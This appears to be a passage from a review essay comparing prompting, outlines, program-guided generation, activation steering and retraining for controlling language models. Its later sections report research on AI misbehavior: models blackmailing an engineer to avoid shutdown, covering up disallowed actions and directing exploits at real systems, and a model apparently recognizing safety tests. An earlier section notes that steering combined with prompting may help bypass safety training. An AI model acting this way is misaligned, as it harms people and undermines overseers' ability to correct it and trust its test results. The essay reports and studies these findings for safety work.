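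AxBench took its concepts from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and these labels tend to describe particular words more than broad ideas. Its scores are therefore better evidence of how well a method gets a model to mention a subject than of how well it controls tone or honesty. AxBench did not test boundary steering.

Later results only partly change the ranking. Yang and colleagues found steering methods that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did, but with larger side effects. Earlier work on ReFT-r1 had shown that training the direction can more than double the score of a difference of means. This training makes steering more competitive but removes one of its advantages, because the developer has to run gradient updates.

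### Steering summaries

A summary is a harder test of steering than an answer that only has to mention a concept, because it also has to stay faithful to its source. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They used 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters and built each steering vector from 100 contrasting pairs. The vectors controlled topic, sentiment and readability in all the models, but produced toxic language only at high strengths, probably because of the models' safety training.

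In the smallest Llama model, steering could change sentiment more than a prompt. The average sentiment score, where higher means more positive, was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, the two methods gave about equal control. The comparison may favor steering slightly, since the researchers could increase the vector's strength but added only a short instruction to each prompt.

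Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, while steering at strengths above 2 damaged it substantially. The models first invented facts that suited the target, especially when the target was sentiment. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Invented facts are worse than clumsy sentences because a reader who hasn't seen the original article can't detect them. Strong steering did less damage to the summaries of larger models.

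Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, a steering vector at strength 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as much as a vector at strength 1.5 alone. Because the combination needs a weaker vector, it should cause less damage. At moderate strengths, the combination also made a small Llama model produce toxic text, which neither method could do alone, so it may make safety training easier to bypass.

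A matching prompt could be particularly useful with boundary steering because it could sustain the effect between boundaries. Braun and colleagues didn't test this.

### An outline as a plan

A prompt can also contain a plan for the text, such as an outline that the user or the model writes. The outline stays in context as ordinary tokens, so the model can attend to it while writing each section.

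Suppose the outline for a story says that a ferry is late, the narrator phones home and the ferry arrives, and the user changes the last item to "the ferry never arrives". The model might then mention a storm warning in the first paragraph to prepare for the new ending. Backward planning would produce the same kind of adjustment, but here the user can read and edit the plan.

In *TreeWriter*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) built an editor around such outlines. It stores a document as a tree, with a broad outline at the top and more detailed outlines on the branches below. A language model can turn an outline into a paragraph, revise the lower levels after the user changes a higher one, or revise an outline to match an edited paragraph. The user can review each change before accepting it. The tree resembles the hierarchy of goals in Flower and Hayes's model.

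Twelve students edited a long article and wrote a short essay with TreeWriter, and did similar tasks in Google Docs with Google's Gemini assistant. Some used TreeWriter first and others used Google Docs first. After the editing task, they rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. For carrying a change of concept through the document, the ratings were 5.5 and 4.58. These ratings measure the students' experience, not whether the paragraphs followed the outlines. TreeWriter used OpenAI's models rather than Gemini, so its tree structure may not explain the whole difference.

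### A plan written as a program

*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to enforce a plan by writing it as a program. One model, the planner, writes a short Python program for the task, and the program controls copies of a smaller model, the followers, as they write the text. It extends several drafts at once, for example by a word or a line of verse. After each step, it scores the drafts, drops those with low scores and copies the better ones. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't change activations.

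If a sentence must have "Glasgow" as its fourth word, the program can insert the word there. When a draft begins "The year begins", the follower assigns "Glasgow" a very low probability as the next word, so the program drops that draft for one where the word fits. Programs can also insert a note before the next step, such as how much is left in a shopping budget.

The planner was GPT-4o, and the followers were copies of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were to write sentences and paragraphs that followed rules about words or length, and to solve puzzles such as writing a poem in a fixed form. The table shows how often the final text met all the requirements.

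| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| Program that scores each step | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| Program that checks only finished texts | 11% | 79% | 25% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% | 99% | 82% |

Checking finished texts helped little on the sentence tasks because the small model almost never produced a valid one. Programs that intervened during writing did better, but enforcing the rules made the sentences less coherent, with an average rating of 5.7 out of 10, compared with 9.0 for Llama alone. This method also works best for requirements that a program can check, such as the number of characters in a sentence. Checking whether a paragraph is gloomy is harder.

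### Editing an outline or changing an activation

Anyone can read an outline and see what an edit has changed, while a steering vector is much harder to read, even with a natural language autoencoder. However, an outline contains only what the model or user wrote down. Cox and colleagues found that models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning, so a model might favor an ending that isn't in its outline.

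An outline should also have a more lasting effect than steering because it stays in the context. The *VERS* experiments suggest that activations altered at a break have little direct influence on most later tokens. In a long document, though, the existing text may come to influence the model more than an outline thousands of tokens earlier. TreeWriter addresses this by giving its writing assistant the current part of the outline and the part above it whenever the user requests a change. This renews the plan where the model is about to write, which is much of what boundary steering attempts to do with vectors.

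Neither steering nor editing an outline guarantees that the model will follow the new plan. Steering at a newline had no clear effect on the rhyme in many models, and a model can skip an outline item or mention it without developing it. A researcher could test an outline's effect by changing one item, generating drafts from the original and edited outlines, and checking whether the matching section changes and whether earlier sections prepare for it. The same test would work for a vector added at a paragraph break, allowing a direct comparison of the two methods. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Grand and colleagues ran this test.

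Vectors have an advantage when a behavior is hard to put into words, or when the user wants to increase it by small amounts. They also don't depend on how well the model follows instructions, which matters most for weak models and for behaviors that training has suppressed.

### Training a behavior into the weights

An outline or a steering vector works only while someone supplies it, whereas retraining makes a lasting change. An early experiment, *Representation Tuning* (2024), compared steering with retraining, using an honesty direction in Llama 2 13B Chat. One version of the model received the direction as a steering vector. Another had its attention weights trained so that its activations pointed along the direction. A third was trained on the correct answer tokens in the usual way.

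Training the direction into the weights worked about as well as the best steering on questions about common misconceptions, and better than training on answer tokens. It had the strongest effect of the three methods on questions about everyday moral choices. The resulting model was also harder to steer toward dishonesty, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose by less than 1 percent in most cases.

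But the direction was imprecise. On simple factual claims, steering toward dishonesty tended to make the model call every claim false, including true ones. Putting a vector into the weights also preserves flaws like this. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and a model that is now several generations old, so it is mainly useful for showing that steering and retraining can share a direction.

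More recent work has examined whether training carries over to situations unlike the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes acted harmfully, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22 to 15 percent.

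They then wrote new examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The AI in these examples was more likely to explain its ethical reasons for refusing to do harm. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3 percent, in effect making the prompted behavior permanent.

In the researchers' most efficient training examples, which were less like the test, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and led to better results on a broader check for misbehavior. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate of harmful actions was 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's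 statement of how Claude should behave.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action alone. They measured behavior and didn't examine the activations, so their results don't show that the training changed the model's plans rather than its words. The training examples that worked better may also have differed from the others in ways besides the reasons they gave.

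Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Test scores alone can mislead. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the scores but not the results of separate audits. They present their methods as only part of the solution.

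What a model learned before fine-tuning may affect how far the fine-tuning generalizes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behavior before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of fine-tuning from the examples alone. Similarly, the effect of a steering vector depends on the model's existing activations.

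### When to use each method

A prompt is the best first choice when a developer can describe the behavior and the model follows instructions well. This covers many requests about topic, tone and format, and even requests to end a line with a particular word. For a long document, an outline adds a plan that the user can check before the model writes the draft. Prompts and outlines are both easy to try, so developers should adopt a steering method only if it outperforms a well-written prompt.

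Steering can substitute for retraining when the developer has access to the model's activations and needs a temporary or adjustable change. For example, a developer can use a steering vector to reduce needless checks in a model's reasoning, and weaken it for problems where the checks matter. Steering can also counteract a prompt. Herbster and colleagues used it to make a model more honest despite instructions in its system prompt to deflect. A second instruction would have conflicted with those already in the prompt.

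Steering is a poor substitute for retraining when the behavior has to hold for everyone who uses the model. A company that publishes a model's weights can't make users add a steering vector, and a vector that works on average may still have the opposite effect on some inputs. Retraining works better in this case, provided that the developer tests the result in situations unlike the training data.

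Steering can supplement retraining by helping researchers check its results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, in which the rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, possibly because the model recognized the tests. To help with the audit, Anthropic's researchers steered the model to reduce this awareness. Retraining would have produced a different model from the one they meant to release, and telling the model in a prompt that the situation was real might have made it more suspicious.
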